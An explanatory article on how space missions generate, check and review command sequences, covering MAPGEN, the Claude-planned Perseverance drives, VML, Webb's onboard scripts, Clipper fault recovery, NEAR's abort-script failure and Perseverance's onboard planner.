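Three JPL engineers, Forest Fisher, Roy Gladden and Teerapat Khanampompan, wrote the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter's version of Autogen and, according to NASA Tech Briefs, the script that checks that orbiter's sequences. They were well placed to know what Autogen might get wrong, but any misunderstanding they had about the spacecraft could have entered both programs.

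### How MAPGEN repaired a plan

Autogen works best when the team has decided what the spacecraft should do. Planning for Spirit and Opportunity was harder because scientists deliberately asked for more observations than a rover had time or energy to make. SAE Mobilus' *Software Generates Sequences of Operations for a Mars Rover* (2002) describes an earlier JPL prototype that could turn a list of rover activities into a command sequence within resource limits and flight rules. The two rovers' teams instead used MAPGEN, which NASA's Ames Research Center developed with JPL.

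*Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*, by Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues, describes a process in which the ground team had 19.5 hours to turn one day's data into the next day's commands. A person called the Tactical Activity Planner built the activity plan with MAPGEN, which chose and timed the activities. Other staff then wrote the command sequences from the approved plan.

MAPGEN combined APGEN with a reasoning program called EUROPA. APGEN alone could detect that a plan broke a rule, but people had to work out how to fix it. EUROPA stored each start and end time as a variable with a permitted range and linked the variables through constraints.

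Suppose a scientist requests photographs that take 30 minutes. MAPGEN adds a heater activity that must run for the 25 minutes before them. A 60-minute drive must follow the photographs, and everything must fit between 10:00 and 14:00.

| Activity | Earliest start | Latest start |
|---|---|---|
| Heater | 10:00 | 12:05 |
| Photographs | 10:25 | 12:30 |
| Drive | 10:55 | 13:00 |

If the planner drags the photographs from 10:25 to 12:00, MAPGEN moves the heater to 11:35. It also moves a drive from 11:00 to 12:30, the closest time that still satisfies the constraints. If the planner tries to drag the photographs to 12:45, they stop at 12:30. MAPGEN makes the smallest changes it can, so each edit keeps most of the planner's earlier choices.

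Constraints can also contradict each other. If somebody adds a rule that the drive must start within 50 minutes of the heater turning on, no plan can satisfy every constraint, because the heater and photographs take 55 minutes. EUROPA finds such contradictions by adding up the minimum and maximum gaps along chains of linked activities. It can then list the conflicting constraints, a set its developers call a "nogood".

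Some flight rules forbid two activities from overlapping but don't specify which comes first. For example, the arm may not move while the rover is driving. MAPGEN picks an order and enforces it, so dragging the first activity later pushes the second one later too. A planner who wants the opposite order can make a "super-move". MAPGEN then takes the activity out of the plan and looks for a legal place near where the planner drops it. If it finds none, it leaves the plan unchanged.

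When an activity was hard to fit into the plan, its priority determined how much effort MAPGEN spent on it before leaving it out. The software could therefore drop an observation from the rover's plan, although the planner could see the rejected request and try again.

MAPGEN never let the plan break an encoded rule, even temporarily, though planners sometimes wanted to work on a plan that broke a rule and fix the plan later. The developers designed a way to switch individual rules off and on, which would also have given teams an obvious way to enter a waiver, but they never had the chance to build it.

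### Why planners avoided the fully automatic plan

The Tactical Activity Planner had to present the plan at an approval meeting, where scientists and mission specialists criticized it, before anyone could turn it into sequences. The planner had to understand the plan, defend it and sign off on it. MAPGEN offered three levels of automation.

| Operation | What the planner chose | What MAPGEN chose | How planners used it |
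|---|---|---|---|
| Plan everything | Nothing beyond the requests and their priorities | Which activities to include, and when | Rarely |
| Plan selected goals | Which requests to add next | Times that satisfied every rule | Often |
| Place selected goals | One activity and a rough time | The closest legal time it could find | For finer control |

The "plan everything" operation scheduled nearly the greatest possible number of observations. But the plans had no structure that was easy to follow, so the planner could not explain them at the meeting. They also ignored preferences that nobody had encoded, such as which cuts would hurt the science least. In early tests, users found a wholly automatic plan too difficult to analyze in the time they had. Adding a few requests at a time produced a similar plan, which they understood because they had watched it being built.

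Bresina and colleagues call the need for better explanations their clearest lesson. A planner who asked why an activity would not fit could receive a nogood, a set of conflicting constraints, with hundreds of entries. In practice, only the developers used these lists while building plans. They were working on ways to make the lists about ten times shorter, but the worst cases would still have dozens of entries. *Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Mission Operations* reports that the teams were nevertheless still using MAPGEN every day more than two years into the mission.

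### The Perseverance drives of December 2025

MAPGEN arranged activities according to rules that people had written. In December 2025, JPL tried software that judged terrain from pictures. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes two drives along the rim of Jezero Crater. JPL worked with the AI company Anthropic and used its Claude models, which can interpret images as well as text.

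Human drivers normally study the terrain and mark a route with waypoints, usually no more than 100 meters apart. For Perseverance's drives on December 8 and 10, an AI model analyzed orbital photographs from HiRISE, the high-resolution camera on the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter, and slope data from digital elevation models. It identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, then generated a continuous path with waypoints. The rover drove 210 meters on the first drive and 246 meters on the second.

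Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes in more detail how Claude wrote the commands. JPL engineers first supplied data and experience from years of rover driving. Claude built the path from ten-meter segments, criticized its own draft and revised the waypoints. It wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a format developed for Spirit and Opportunity, so the existing ground tools could process them.

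Engineers then ran the commands through JPL's "digital twin" of the rover, a simulation the team uses every day. JPL reports that they verified more than 500,000 telemetry variables to make sure the commands were compatible with the flight software. That number reflects how much of the rover the simulator covers, not how accurately it models the terrain.

JPL's announcement describes the route as created without the input of human route planners, while Anthropic reports that JPL's engineers reviewed it and made minor changes. Both accounts can be right if JPL means the first draft. In one narrow corridor, photographs taken from the ground gave a clearer view of sand ripples on both sides, and the drivers divided the route there more precisely than Claude had. JPL describes Claude's data as the same that human planners rely on, but Claude had not received those photographs. The review was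 useful because the reviewers had evidence that Claude lacked.

### What the rover decided for itself

Perseverance's navigation software, AutoNav, can steer around obstacles between waypoints, so the waypoints did not fix the rover's exact path. Maimone, Verma and colleagues (2026) write in *Roving on the Edge* that in its standard mode the rover avoids obstacles it detects with stereo cameras, as well as "keep-out zones" that human planners draw in advance. In another mode it follows the path sent from Earth. In the text they put the share of autonomous driving at over 90%, but in their table, which runs to the day after the second AI-planned drive, the standard autonomous mode accounts for 75% of the distance and the path-following mode for 23%.

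An animation of the December 10 drive shows the paths AutoNav considered. Human planners use it afterwards to see why the rover chose one path over another, according to JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars*. Claude's waypoints were therefore reviewed before the drive, but the rover's choices of path between them were not. This is true of any AutoNav drive, whoever writes the waypoints. In a NASA blog entry on drives spread over several sols, JPL roboticist Vandi Verma explains that when the team plans an autonomous drive, it can't know exactly where the previous one will end.

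AutoNav also makes the drives harder to interpret. If a waypoint had led toward a boulder, the rover might have steered around the boulder, and the drive would still have counted as a success. AutoNav gives less protection against sand that looks flat, although the rover's slip limits can stop it before it digs in.

### How much two drives can establish

The drives show that a language model can write a rover route in the team's own command format, and that the route can pass JPL's simulation and reach the end with small edits, but two drives are too few to establish a success rate. In Verma and colleagues' count of earlier drives, about 91% of those that started finished successfully. If AI-planned routes succeeded only half the time, two successes in a row would still happen one time in four. At 95% confidence, two successes rule out only success rates below about 22%. To have an 80% chance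 of detecting a fall from 91% to 81%, JPL would need about 190 drives of each kind.

The distances were ordinary for Perseverance, which had covered 411.7 meters in one sol the previous June. Human planners also misjudge terrain. In autumn 2024 the team expected one slope on the crater rim to be easy because it looked like ground rovers had crossed before. The surface was loose, and many drives ended in faults before the drivers found a rockier way up. A fair test would compare AI and human routes over the same ground, including difficult ground, and count the edits each needed.

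Anthropic, which sells Claude, reports the engineers' estimate that using the model this way will halve route-planning time. The estimate is a forecast, and JPL's announcement doesn't repeat it. The effect on safety would depend on where the time is saved. If Claude saves an hour of drawing waypoints and the drivers still spend as long checking them, the team gains an hour with little added risk. If the drivers also check faster because the route looks finished, part of the time saved is review time. Multi-sol drives already squeeze command writing and review into a single planning day, as Verma notes, so the drivers would be tempted to shorten the review.

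There is little public evidence of follow-up to the December drives. Loupia (2026) reported in August, in *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars*, that NASA was testing an AI tool for preparing the rover's routes, but this may refer to those same drives. *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) describes scheduling software that is a separate development, because it makes its decisions on the rover after the last human check.

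### Whether people read a machine's plan as closely

The best direct evidence comes from MAPGEN and concerns understanding more than attention. Planners found fully automatic plans harder to analyze than plans they had built in steps. They mostly stopped using the automatic operation rather than approve plans they couldn't follow, probably in part because they had to defend the plans to colleagues. A planner who only had to click "approve" might have behaved differently. Bresina and colleagues did not count the errors that reviewers caught in either kind of plan.

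The December drives don't settle the matter either, because engineers who knew they were reviewing the first AI-planned drive on another planet had good reason to be careful. Their hundredth such review, after 99 uneventful ones, would be a better test.

A reviewer can't question a program the way they would a colleague, who can explain why the route passes left of a rock and admit to being unsure about the next stretch. A language model can produce a reason when asked, but the reason may not reflect how it chose the route. Generated commands also tend to be neat even when the judgment behind them is poor, which makes carelessness harder to spot.

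Language models also weaken the case for reviewing the process instead of each product. An engineer can read Autogen's definition of an activity and know what it will generate, but can't read Claude's rule for crossing a sand ripple in the same way, and a slightly different photograph could lead to a different route. Until a mission has a long record with such a tool, its drivers have to judge every route individually.

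To measure how authorship affects review, the team could plant errors in practice routes and tell reviewers, at random, that a colleague or a program had written each route. If reviewers found 80% of the errors in routes labeled as a colleague's, about 80 planted errors under each label would usually be enough to detect a drop to 60% in routes labeled as a program's.

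## Sequences that branch on events on board

A reviewer can read a fixed sequence in the order the spacecraft will run it. In a conditional sequence, the next step depends on what the spacecraft detects, so the reviewer has to consider several possible orders. Missions use conditional sequences when the spacecraft must respond before controllers on Earth can, but people still want to write and inspect every possible response.

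### From a timed list to a planner

Sequences differ in how much they leave to the flight software. The Ka-band radio and its 300-second warm-up can illustrate the range.

| Form | What the flight software settles | Ka-band example |
|---|---|---|
| Timed list | Nothing | Turn on the modulator at 14:00 |
| Waiting for completion | When the next command starts | Turn on the modulator when the warm-up ends |
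| If-then branch | Which of the written commands run | Skip the warm-up if the amplifier is already warm |
| Loop with a limit | How many times commands repeat, up to a maximum | Try up to three times to start the amplifier |
| State machine | Which of the written states comes next | Move between off, warming up, transmitting and faulty |
| Stored contingency script | Whether a prepared response runs | Shut down the radio if the amplifier overheats |
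| Planner | Which activities happen, and in what order | Decide whether to transmit before or after taking pictures |

A contingency script may be a plain list of commands. The trigger is the conditional part, and it may be in the fault protection software instead of the sequence. A reviewer who reads only the script therefore sees which commands would run but not the conditions that would start them.

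### Writing the branches

Engineers write conditional sequences in languages that resemble ordinary programming languages. According to NASA, Chris Grasso created one of them, Virtual Machine Language (VML), while working at Lockheed Martin. Grasso and Lock (2014) report in *Flight-Ground Integration* that 15 of the agency's deep-space missions had used VML by then, most recently the Mars orbiter MAVEN.

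According to NASA's *Virtual Machine Language 2.1*, the language's original core could run several sequences at once but had only rudimentary branching. Later versions added loops, procedures with parameters, and reactions to telemetry. A team can store procedures on board as named blocks and call them, as Curiosity's team does with its reused sequences. *Virtual Machine Language* (2005) mentions aerobraking, in which an orbiter uses atmospheric drag to change its orbit, as one task these blocks can support.

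This block, in simplified pseudocode and not actual VML, starts the Ka-band radio and sends the day's data:

```
block SEND_DATA(max_tries)
    tries = 0
    ready = false
    while not ready and tries < max_tries
        tries = tries + 1
        turn on amplifier
        wait 300 seconds
        if amplifier status is normal
            ready = true
        else
            turn off amplifier
            wait 600 seconds
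        end if
    end while
    if ready
        turn on modulator
        start transmission
    else
        record failure for Earth
    end if
end block
```

If the team calls the block with a limit of three tries, only four command sequences are possible. The amplifier can start normally on the first, second or third try, or fail all three times. Transmission would begin after 5, 20 or 35 minutes, and the block would stop trying after 45. A reviewer can check all four cases by hand, and would notice that the ground antenna has to be receiving well after 35 minutes.

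Whoever calls the block sets the limit, though. If an operator typed 30 instead of 3, a broken amplifier would switch on and off for seven and a half hours. An engineer reviewing only the block would not see the mistake, so someone also has to check the value in each call.

Two sequences that each look correct on their own can break the flight rule when they run in parallel. If one switches the amplifier off and on again late in the other's wait, the status is still normal at 300 seconds, so the modulator turns on too soon.

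VML can also build a command on board from calculated values. The reviewer then sees the formula for an argument instead of its value, and a static checker has no value to compare with the forbidden ones. The team has to either limit the result in the sequence or work out the range of values the formula can produce.

Version 2.1 added state machines, and the software can check the conditions for many transitions in parallel. NASA Tech Briefs promotes state machines as a way to build reactive systems without developing expensive flight software. This saves money only if the team reviews the state machine as carefully as it would review software, because a file that arrives through the ordinary sequence process can now do much of what software does.

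### Webb's observing scripts

The Hubble Space Telescope runs its commands at fixed times. If it can't find the guide star it uses to stay steady, it sits idle until the next observation's start time, as Zonak explains in *Event-Driven Operations, OSS and JWST*. The Space Telescope Science Institute operates both Hubble and the James Webb Space Telescope. Its engineers wanted to avoid this idle time on Webb, which is out of contact with its controllers for about two-thirds of each day.

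Webb launched in December 2021 with a set of JavaScript programs on board. *The JWST Observation Plan Executive* (Zak and Crawford, 2025) describes the top-level program. About once a week, the ground sends it a list of "visits" that adds about ten days of work. A visit is one pointing of the telescope and its associated observations. Each has an earliest start time, a latest start time and a latest end time.

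The executive processes the visits in the order listed. It waits if a visit's start window hasn't opened and skips the visit if the window has closed. Otherwise it runs the visit's activities by calling other scripts, which generate the individual commands and check telemetry after each one.

Suppose a six-hour visit starts at 09:00, and the next may start at any time between 08:00 and 17:00. If the telescope fails to find its guide star at 09:20, the executive can move to the next visit almost at once. Under a fixed timetable with the second visit at 15:00, the telescope would be idle for 5 hours and 40 minutes.

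The scripts respond to more serious problems according to their severity. If one instrument fails, the executive marks it as unavailable and skips any activity that needs it until people on Earth resolve the problem. If another part of the system communicates with the scripts in a completely unexpected way, the scripts stop and the whole science module enters a protective mode called safe haven. Recovery is slow, according to IEEE-HKN's *James Webb Telescope Issue*.

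The flexible timing makes it harder to plan visits that have to happen at a particular time, because planners can't predict exactly when the preceding visits will finish (Henry and Kinzel, 2012, *High-level simulation of JWST event-driven operations*).

Hubble's ground system already used written instructions to expand standard observations into commands, and Webb's engineers put a readable equivalent on the spacecraft. *Event-driven James Webb Space Telescope operations using on-board JavaScripts* reports that the engineers based script development on the process that had worked for Hubble's last six instruments. Controllers can start or stop the observation plan and add or delete visits. NASA's next large space telescope, Roman, is adopting the same approach.

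### Clipper's recovery timelines

Missing a visit is usually acceptable for Webb, but Europa Clipper has about 40 flybys of Jupiter's moon Europa planned, at least 14 days apart. It will spend only about four hours close to the moon on each, and radiation near Jupiter could reset its main computer during those hours. A signal takes about an hour and a half to travel to Earth and back, so if the spacecraft went into safe mode and waited for instructions, it would probably lose most of the flyby.

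*Validation of Fault-Tolerant Plans for Europa Clipper*, by Schaffer, Chien and Ferguson, describes a proposed remedy called an Activity Restart Timeline, a table that lists the state each instrument and subsystem should be in during each period of the flyby. The team would uplink it alongside the normal sequence. After a reset, the flight software would look up the current time in the table, run prepared commands to restore the listed states, and then rejoin the normal sequence.

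Another study had considered letting the spacecraft work out its own recovery plan. Schaffer and colleagues prefer a prepared plan because the people with a stake in the mission can validate and approve it beforehand. On Clipper, those people include science teams that have negotiated what each instrument will do during a flyby. If onboard software dropped one team's observations to save another's, it could undo that agreement without either team being consulted.

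A prepared timeline also fits the ordinary review process. Nobody on Earth approves the decision to run a particular recovery, but reviewers have had the chance to read its commands. Because the spacecraft selects only from examined options, it has less authority than it would have had with the onboard scheduler that JPL's rover engineers proposed in 2007 and didn't get. Webb's scripts fit this process less neatly, because reviewers approve the script and its parameters while the script produces the commands.

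### Counting the paths

Reading every branch of a sequence becomes a less reliable check as the number of branches grows. A sequence with ten independent two-way branch points has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible paths. A person could read all 20 branches in an afternoon and still not have considered most of those paths.

A sequence with ten two-way branches can follow 1,024 paths, which would take 17 hours to simulate at one minute each. Twenty branches give 1,048,576 paths, or two years of simulation. These totals do not account for differences in timing along the same path. For example, an amplifier may warm up during an instrument calibration or after it, and the spacecraft would draw more power at once if the two overlapped.

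Two test runs can exercise each of the ten branches both ways, and six well-chosen runs can cover every combination of outcomes for any two branches. A fault that needs three particular outcomes together could still go undetected. Model checkers, such as the one Stone and colleagues tried at JPL, search the paths automatically, but their results depend on the accuracy of the model.

Designers can also reduce the number of combinations that reviewers must check. At the end of each Webb visit, the executive runs a standard set of cleanup tasks so that the state left by one visit doesn't affect the next. If ten visits can each succeed or fail, and each starts from the same state, a reviewer has 20 cases to consider instead of 1,024.

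Some things carry over from one visit to the next, such as the space left on the data recorder and the momentum stored in the wheels that turn the telescope. The executive therefore checks both. If it predicts that the next visit would build up too much momentum, it first starts a procedure to unload some. Without these checks, the ground team would have to work through every combination of completed and skipped visits to predict the recorder space and momentum.

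### Checking a fault that can strike at any moment

Clipper's timeline has few branches, but a reset could occur at any second of the flyby. Commands in the normal sequence would have no effect during the reset and recovery, which may take several minutes. Skipping those commands could cause a flight rule violation much later, which separate checks of the normal sequence and the recovery commands would miss.

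Schaffer and colleagues built a prototype, ARTcritic, that checks the two files together. It treats a fault as a single block of activity with four phases:

1. The computer resets.
2. Fault protection restores the basic functions, such as control of pointing and temperature.
3. The timeline's commands restore the instruments.
4. The normal sequence resumes.

The program inserts this block at a chosen time, predicts the rest of the plan and looks for broken rules. It then repeats the process at other times. If a fault at one moment breaks a rule and a fault at another doesn't, the program keeps halving the interval between them until it finds where the result changes. It outputs a list of the periods in which a fault would break a rule.

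One test concerned a magnetometer then planned for the probe. The normal sequence switched it to a high data rate near Europa and back to a low rate afterwards, and the first draft of the timeline copied the same switching times. The program found that a reset just before the return to the low rate would block that command. The instrument would go on recording at the high rate until the recovery, and its memory would overflow. (The researchers had made the memory unrealistically small to test the program.)

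They corrected this by having the timeline switch to the low rate slightly earlier than the normal sequence does. A reset near the end of the high-rate period would then lose some good data but break no rule. The earlier switch also allowed for the delay between the software reading the table and acting on it. Without that margin, the software could restore a state that had just gone out of date.

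The same adjustment caused a new violation when they applied it to the ice-penetrating radar. The radar runs its own stored program during the flyby, and if a fault occurred near the end, the recovery would now switch the radar off while that program was still running. They had to move the radar's shutdown time back. An experienced reviewer who had learned from the magnetometer could easily have approved the mistake, since it followed a rule that had just worked.

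If the prototype tests a fault at minute 10 and another at minute 20 and both are harmless, it assumes that everything between them is harmless too, so it would miss a dangerous period from minute 13 to minute 15. Schaffer and colleagues propose to fix this by tracing cause and effect through the plan to find which moments to test. They had also modeled only four instruments and had to guess how the unfinished fault protection software would behave.

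The checks cover only one fault per flyby. If a fault could matter at 100 distinct moments, there are 100 single faults to check but 4,950 pairs. The mission avoided checking the pairs by deciding that a second fault in the same flyby would put the spacecraft into safe mode, even though the rest of the flyby would be lost.

### NEAR's abort script

When the Near Earth Asteroid Rendezvous spacecraft (NEAR) fired its main engine on December 20, 1998, it had to be prepared for only two outcomes, a completed burn or an abort. *The NEAR Rendezvous Burn Anomaly of December 1998* (Hoffman, Ebert and colleagues, 1999), the investigating board's report, shows how an error in the abort branch went undetected.

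During a burn, NEAR used its large thrusters to control its orientation. A script for a normal ending would have handed control back to the reaction wheels. The script for an aborted burn lacked the command to do this. When the jolt of engine start-up tripped a safety limit, the following happened:

1. The software began a 19-degree turn toward a safe orientation, using the large thrusters.
2. After 24 seconds, the abort script cut power to the thrusters. The wheels took over by default, but the spacecraft was already turning too fast for them to stop it in time, and it swung past the Sun.
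3. About 38 minutes after the abort, the spacecraft fired thrusters to shed the excess momentum. When it had finished, the thrusters kept their power for a few more seconds. Because the setting was still wrong, the software used them to turn back toward the Sun, which added momentum again.
4. After a second attempt, fault protection switched to a backup computer, which started with the correct setting.

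NEAR went on firing its thrusters at intervals for hours afterward. It was out of contact for 27 hours and lost 29 kg of fuel. The board ran 128 simulations but never fully explained why the trouble continued. In the simulations, the spacecraft recovered soon after the switch unless the investigators added another failure. The missing command started the loss of control but can't account for all of it. The board still thought that without the script error, NEAR could probably have used a backup burn and entered orbit in January 1999, 13 months earlier than it did.

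An outside board had examined the mission's readiness in October, and on December 7 the operations team reviewed the script's commands in detail with the guidance and control engineers. The spacecraft's system engineer, one of the two people who best understood the overall design, did not take part. The review missed the omission. A missing line is harder to spot than a wrong one because reviewers have no text to question.

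The team also simulated the burn, but it ran only the successful case on the simulator that could run the actual scripts. That simulator was difficult to use and often gave strange results, which discourages thorough testing. After the accident, every simulation of the abort showed the fault, so running that case once beforehand would have revealed it.

A line-by-line comparison with the script for the mission's only earlier main-engine burn, in July 1997, would also have exposed the missing command, which the earlier script contained. The board couldn't establish when or why the command had disappeared, though the team had changed scripting tools between the burns and moved some old scripts across by hand. The 1997 script never had to run in flight. Santo (2002), in *NEAR Spacecraft Flight System Performance*, attributes this to luck, since the engine gave a similar jolt that time but the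 spacecraft was 10% heavier and stayed within the limit.

Emergency branches tend to run rarely, so flight experience doesn't correct them, and they run when the spacecraft is already in trouble. The board recommended simulating both failures and successes for critical events, and having the system engineer sign every critical script.

It also criticized NEAR's safe modes for having "too many logical paths and branches". Several onboard timers were set to the same 300 seconds, so tiny timing differences could decide which expired first. Perhaps for this reason, the simulated spacecraft switched to its backup computer after one attempt to shed momentum in some runs and after two in otherwise similar ones. A reviewer reading the rules would have had trouble predicting which would happen.

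### Where a conditional sequence ends

One way to tell a conditional sequence from a planner is to ask whether a reviewer could have listed every order in which the commands might run. The block that starts the Ka-band radio has four such orders. A reviewer could also have listed every order for NEAR's burn script, but a list is useful only if somebody checks each path on it.

Webb is harder to classify. Its visits always run in the order people listed them, so ten visits that can each succeed or fail have 1,024 possible outcomes. But a visit can run activities in parallel with no fixed order between their commands, and two parallel sequences of ten commands each can interleave in 184,756 ways. Most of these differences are harmless because the commands go to separate instruments, so it makes sense to list only the orders of commands that can affect one another. Webb passes by that standard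 if the engineers have correctly identified what the instruments share.

If the software could rearrange the ten visits as well as skip some, the number of possible sequences would rise from 1,024 to 9,864,101. A reviewer could perhaps write a program to list them all but couldn't judge each one, and the spacecraft might run a sequence that nobody had thought of.

State machines fall between the two. A machine that can return to an earlier state can follow paths of any length, so a reviewer cannot list every path but can list the transitions. Five states have at most 20 transitions between different states, and a person can examine the condition and commands for each. *Hybrid Autonomy Framework for a Future Mars Science Helicopter* (2025) proposes a state machine for the overall structure of a flight, combined with behavior trees, which are branching structures that select actions as conditions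 change. A reviewer could approve each transition and action in such a design without knowing how a particular flight would go.

Whether reviewers can examine every possible outcome of a sequence depends partly on how much time they have. Checking 1,024 outcomes may be manageable for a block that a mission will reuse for years and impossible for a plan that goes up the same evening. When there are too many outcomes to examine, the people responsible can approve only the rules the software uses to choose among them.

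## Flight rules as constraints inside an onboard planner

A ground team can check a fixed sequence against the flight rules because the commands are already in order. An onboard planner is flight software that chooses or schedules activities itself, within goals and constraints that people set on Earth, so the team can't check the final schedule before uplink. The rules therefore have to go on board with the activities, in a form the planner can apply to each choice.

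### How a planner represents a day

A planner works with activities, states, resources and time. An activity is a task such as a drive or an observation, with an expected duration and a range of permitted start times. It usually stands for one or more command sequences that people have written, so the planner arranges commands rather than composing them. A state is a condition such as "arm stowed" or "amplifier on". A resource is something that activities use up or share, such as battery charge or a radio.

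For each state and resource, the planner keeps a timeline of predicted values from the present to the end of the plan. To place an activity, it looks for a time when the activity would not break a limit on any timeline. Flight rules become limits on these timelines, and four rules from earlier show the common forms these limits take.

| Form | Flight rule | Effect on the schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | Warm instruments before use | An observation can start only once the instrument is warm, so the planner adds heating before it |
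| Exclusion | Keep the arm stowed while driving | A drive and an arm activity never overlap |
| Minimum separation | Wait 300 seconds between the amplifier and the modulator | The second activity starts at least 300 seconds after the first |
| Resource floor | Keep the battery at least 40% charged | The planner rejects any placement that would take the predicted charge below 40% at any later time |

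These limits apply to predictions. If the planner's battery model overestimates the charge by 5 percentage points, the predicted charge can stay at the 40% floor while the real charge falls to 35%. A simulator on Earth can make the same error, but the onboard planner can replace its prediction with a new measurement each time it replans.

On the ground, a team with a waiver can send a sequence despite the checker's warning. An onboard planner would leave the activity out, so the team has to change the constraint. Lowering the battery floor to 35% for one approved observation would also lower it for every other activity in the plan, unless the software allowed an exception for that observation.

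### An illustration: a drive that ends 40 minutes early

This illustration uses invented numbers and simpler rules than any real rover's. The planner expects a drive to last from 11:00 to 13:00, but it ends at 12:20. The next activity is a 40-minute observation planned for 13:00, which the team allows to start at any time from 12:00 to 14:15. Before starting it early, the planner has to check four things:

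- **The drive's outcome.** If the observation makes sense only at the destination, the drive must have succeeded. A rover that got stuck in sand would also have stopped early.
- **Heating.** The instrument needs 25 minutes of heating, so the observation can't start before 12:45. The rover gains 15 minutes, not 40.
- **The communication window.** The rover must not observe while it sends data to an orbiter from 13:45 to 14:00. An observation starting at 12:45 would end at 13:25, well before then.
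- **The battery floor.** The charge must stay at or above 40%. It is 50% at 12:20, lower than the team predicted, because the morning was cold.

Suppose the rover uses 4 points of charge per hour while awake, plus 2 for heating, 3 for observing and 4 for transmitting. While it sleeps, its generator restores 3 points per hour. The heater stays on during the observation.

| Time | Activity | Charge at the end |
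|---|---|---|
| 12:20–12:45 | Heating | 47.5% |
| 12:45–13:25 | Observation | 41.5% |
| 13:25–13:45 | Sleep | 42.5% |
| 13:45–14:00 | Transmission | 40.5% |

All four checks pass if the drive succeeded, so the planner can start the observation at 12:45. If the floor were 41%, a check of the observation alone would still pass, but the transmission would then take the battery below it. The planner therefore has to check the rest of the plan as well as the activity it is placing.

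If the rover instead stayed awake and kept to the planned start of 13:00, the charge would fall to 38.75% after the transmission, which would break the rule. Starting early saves enough energy for the observation to satisfy the rule.

If the instrument were colder and needed 70 minutes of heating, it would be ready at 13:30, and the observation would overlap the transmission. The planner would have to wait until 14:00, if the battery allowed it, or drop the observation.

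### Two earlier planners

NASA tested an onboard planner in May 1999 on Deep Space 1, a probe for trying out new technology. The software, Remote Agent, combined a planner that built a schedule from goals and constraints, an executive that checked the conditions for each step as it issued the commands, and a diagnosis program that compared sensor readings with a model of the spacecraft. During the test, a timing fault in the executive's code stalled it, so it did not shut down the ion engine when the plan required. Controllers ended the run and completed the remaining tests a few days later. The planner's constraints couldn't have prevented this, because they determined which plans were legal and the fault was in the code that carried them out.

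A few years later, Goddard's EO-1 satellite began running software that could analyze its own images and schedule new observations based on them. Its planner, CASPER, checked the operating constraints as it built the schedule. A separate executive then applied its own rules before passing the commands on. Beneath both, the satellite's original flight software kept its fault protection, which could put the satellite into safe mode whatever the source of a command. An error in CASPER's constraints could therefore do harm only if the other two layers also failed to catch it.

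*In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) reports that CASPER's developers tested it with typical, extreme and random values. JPL engineers proposed CASPER as the scheduler for Spirit and Opportunity in 2007, but Hazelrig and colleagues record that the project approved only AEGIS, software that chooses rocks for the instruments to examine.

### What people specify for Perseverance

Perseverance's On Board Planner took over the rover's daily schedule on October 5, 2023. It replaced the master sequence, which had fixed the order of activities, the times when the rover woke and slept, and the heating. The team now sends a plan file with up to 100 activities. People still write the sequences inside each activity, as well as these parts of the plan:

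- the priority of each activity and the window in which it may run
- which activities depend on others
- which activities may overlap
- the minimum and maximum battery charge, the peak power, and the charge that must remain when the next plan takes over
- which activities are optional, meaning that the rover should run them only if it has energy and time to spare

A dependency can require that another activity has finished, that it has succeeded, or that it has either finished or dropped out of the schedule. For example, photographing the ground under the rover's new position might require only that the drive has finished, since the photographs are still useful if the rover stopped short. An arm activity at the destination would require that the drive succeeded.

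Parjan and Gaines describe a cautious way to handle mistakes in these references. If a dependency names an activity that is in neither the current plan nor the last two, the software treats the condition as false, even when the condition is that the missing activity has *not* run. A mistyped reference therefore prevents the activity that contains it from running, and the team will probably notice. By contrast, the misspelled command name in the published LADEE rule silently switched off half of a check.

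The ground software converts each activity's needs into a limited set of resource flags, and two activities that have the same flag can't run at the same time. For example, three instruments share the rover's mast, and three tools share the end of its arm.

### What the planner decides

Within those limits, the planner chooses when each activity starts, when the rover wakes and sleeps, and when the heaters run. It can also reorder activities where the plan allows, and leave an activity out.

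The scheduler takes activities in order of priority, puts each where it satisfies the constraints, and never moves it afterward. Parjan and Gaines explain that this makes the schedule worse but saves a lot of computation. Perseverance's processor runs at 133 MHz, and the planner has to share it with the rest of the flight software.

The shortcut can leave out an observation that would have fit. Suppose two one-hour observations can't overlap. The more important one may start between 10:00 and 13:00, and the other must start at 10:00. The software puts the important one at 10:00 and then has no room for the other, although starting the important one at 11:00 would have allowed both. The schedule breaks no rule, but a person would have fit both in. The team can avoid this by giving the less flexible observation a higher priority or by narrowing the important one's window.

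Hazelrig and colleagues report that experienced operators sometimes expected the rover to save energy by grouping activities. They had to learn that nine times out of ten an activity starts as early as its window allows, even if that wastes energy. The ground planning program uses the same scheduling algorithms as the rover, so operators can see this behavior in advance and adjust the windows.

A second part of the software carries out the schedule. It can start an activity early if the rover is idle, or extend the heating and delay the activity if the hardware is colder than predicted. It cancels the attempt if the delay grows too long and returns the activity to the scheduler, which tries to find another place for it.

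The scheduler runs again when a new plan starts, when the rover wakes, when an activity fails or ends much earlier or later than expected, and at regular intervals. An activity scheduled for the current moment could be late before the run ended, so the scheduler places no new activities in a short period just ahead. Over the planner's first 656 sols, the scheduler ran 10,688 times, or about 16 times per sol.

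Heating is the hardest part because motors and instruments have to be warm before they move, and the warm-up time depends on the hour of day and on whether a neighboring activity has already warmed the same hardware. The software simplifies the problem by dividing time into 10-minute steps and assuming the temperature is constant within each one.

Measuring the real temperature can also improve the scientific data. Under the master sequence, the team planned heating for the coldest likely conditions, so it often overheated SHERLOC, a spectrometer on the arm. The instrument works above a minimum temperature but gives its best data in a narrower range. The planner can start heating later on a warm day, or begin the observation as soon as the instrument is ready.

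### How JPL tested it

There were too many possible schedules to test one by one, so JPL's engineers tested the planner's individual abilities, such as keeping the battery above its minimum charge. Parjan and Gaines report that the tests for the first release covered 154 requirements in 32 groups.

In one test, activity C required that A had succeeded and B had finished. D could run if C had either finished or been removed. When the engineers forced A to fail, the scheduler removed C and still ran D, as the team intended. If D had simply required C to finish, one failure would have blocked everything after it.

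Most of the tests used a software copy of the rover that ran six times faster than real time. For the more difficult heating tests, the engineers used a testbed with two copies of the rover's computer, and for complete rehearsals they used a nearly identical rover on Earth. The tests took place after the rover had been on Mars for about 500 sols, so the engineers could also convert real plans into the new format and see how the planner would have run them.

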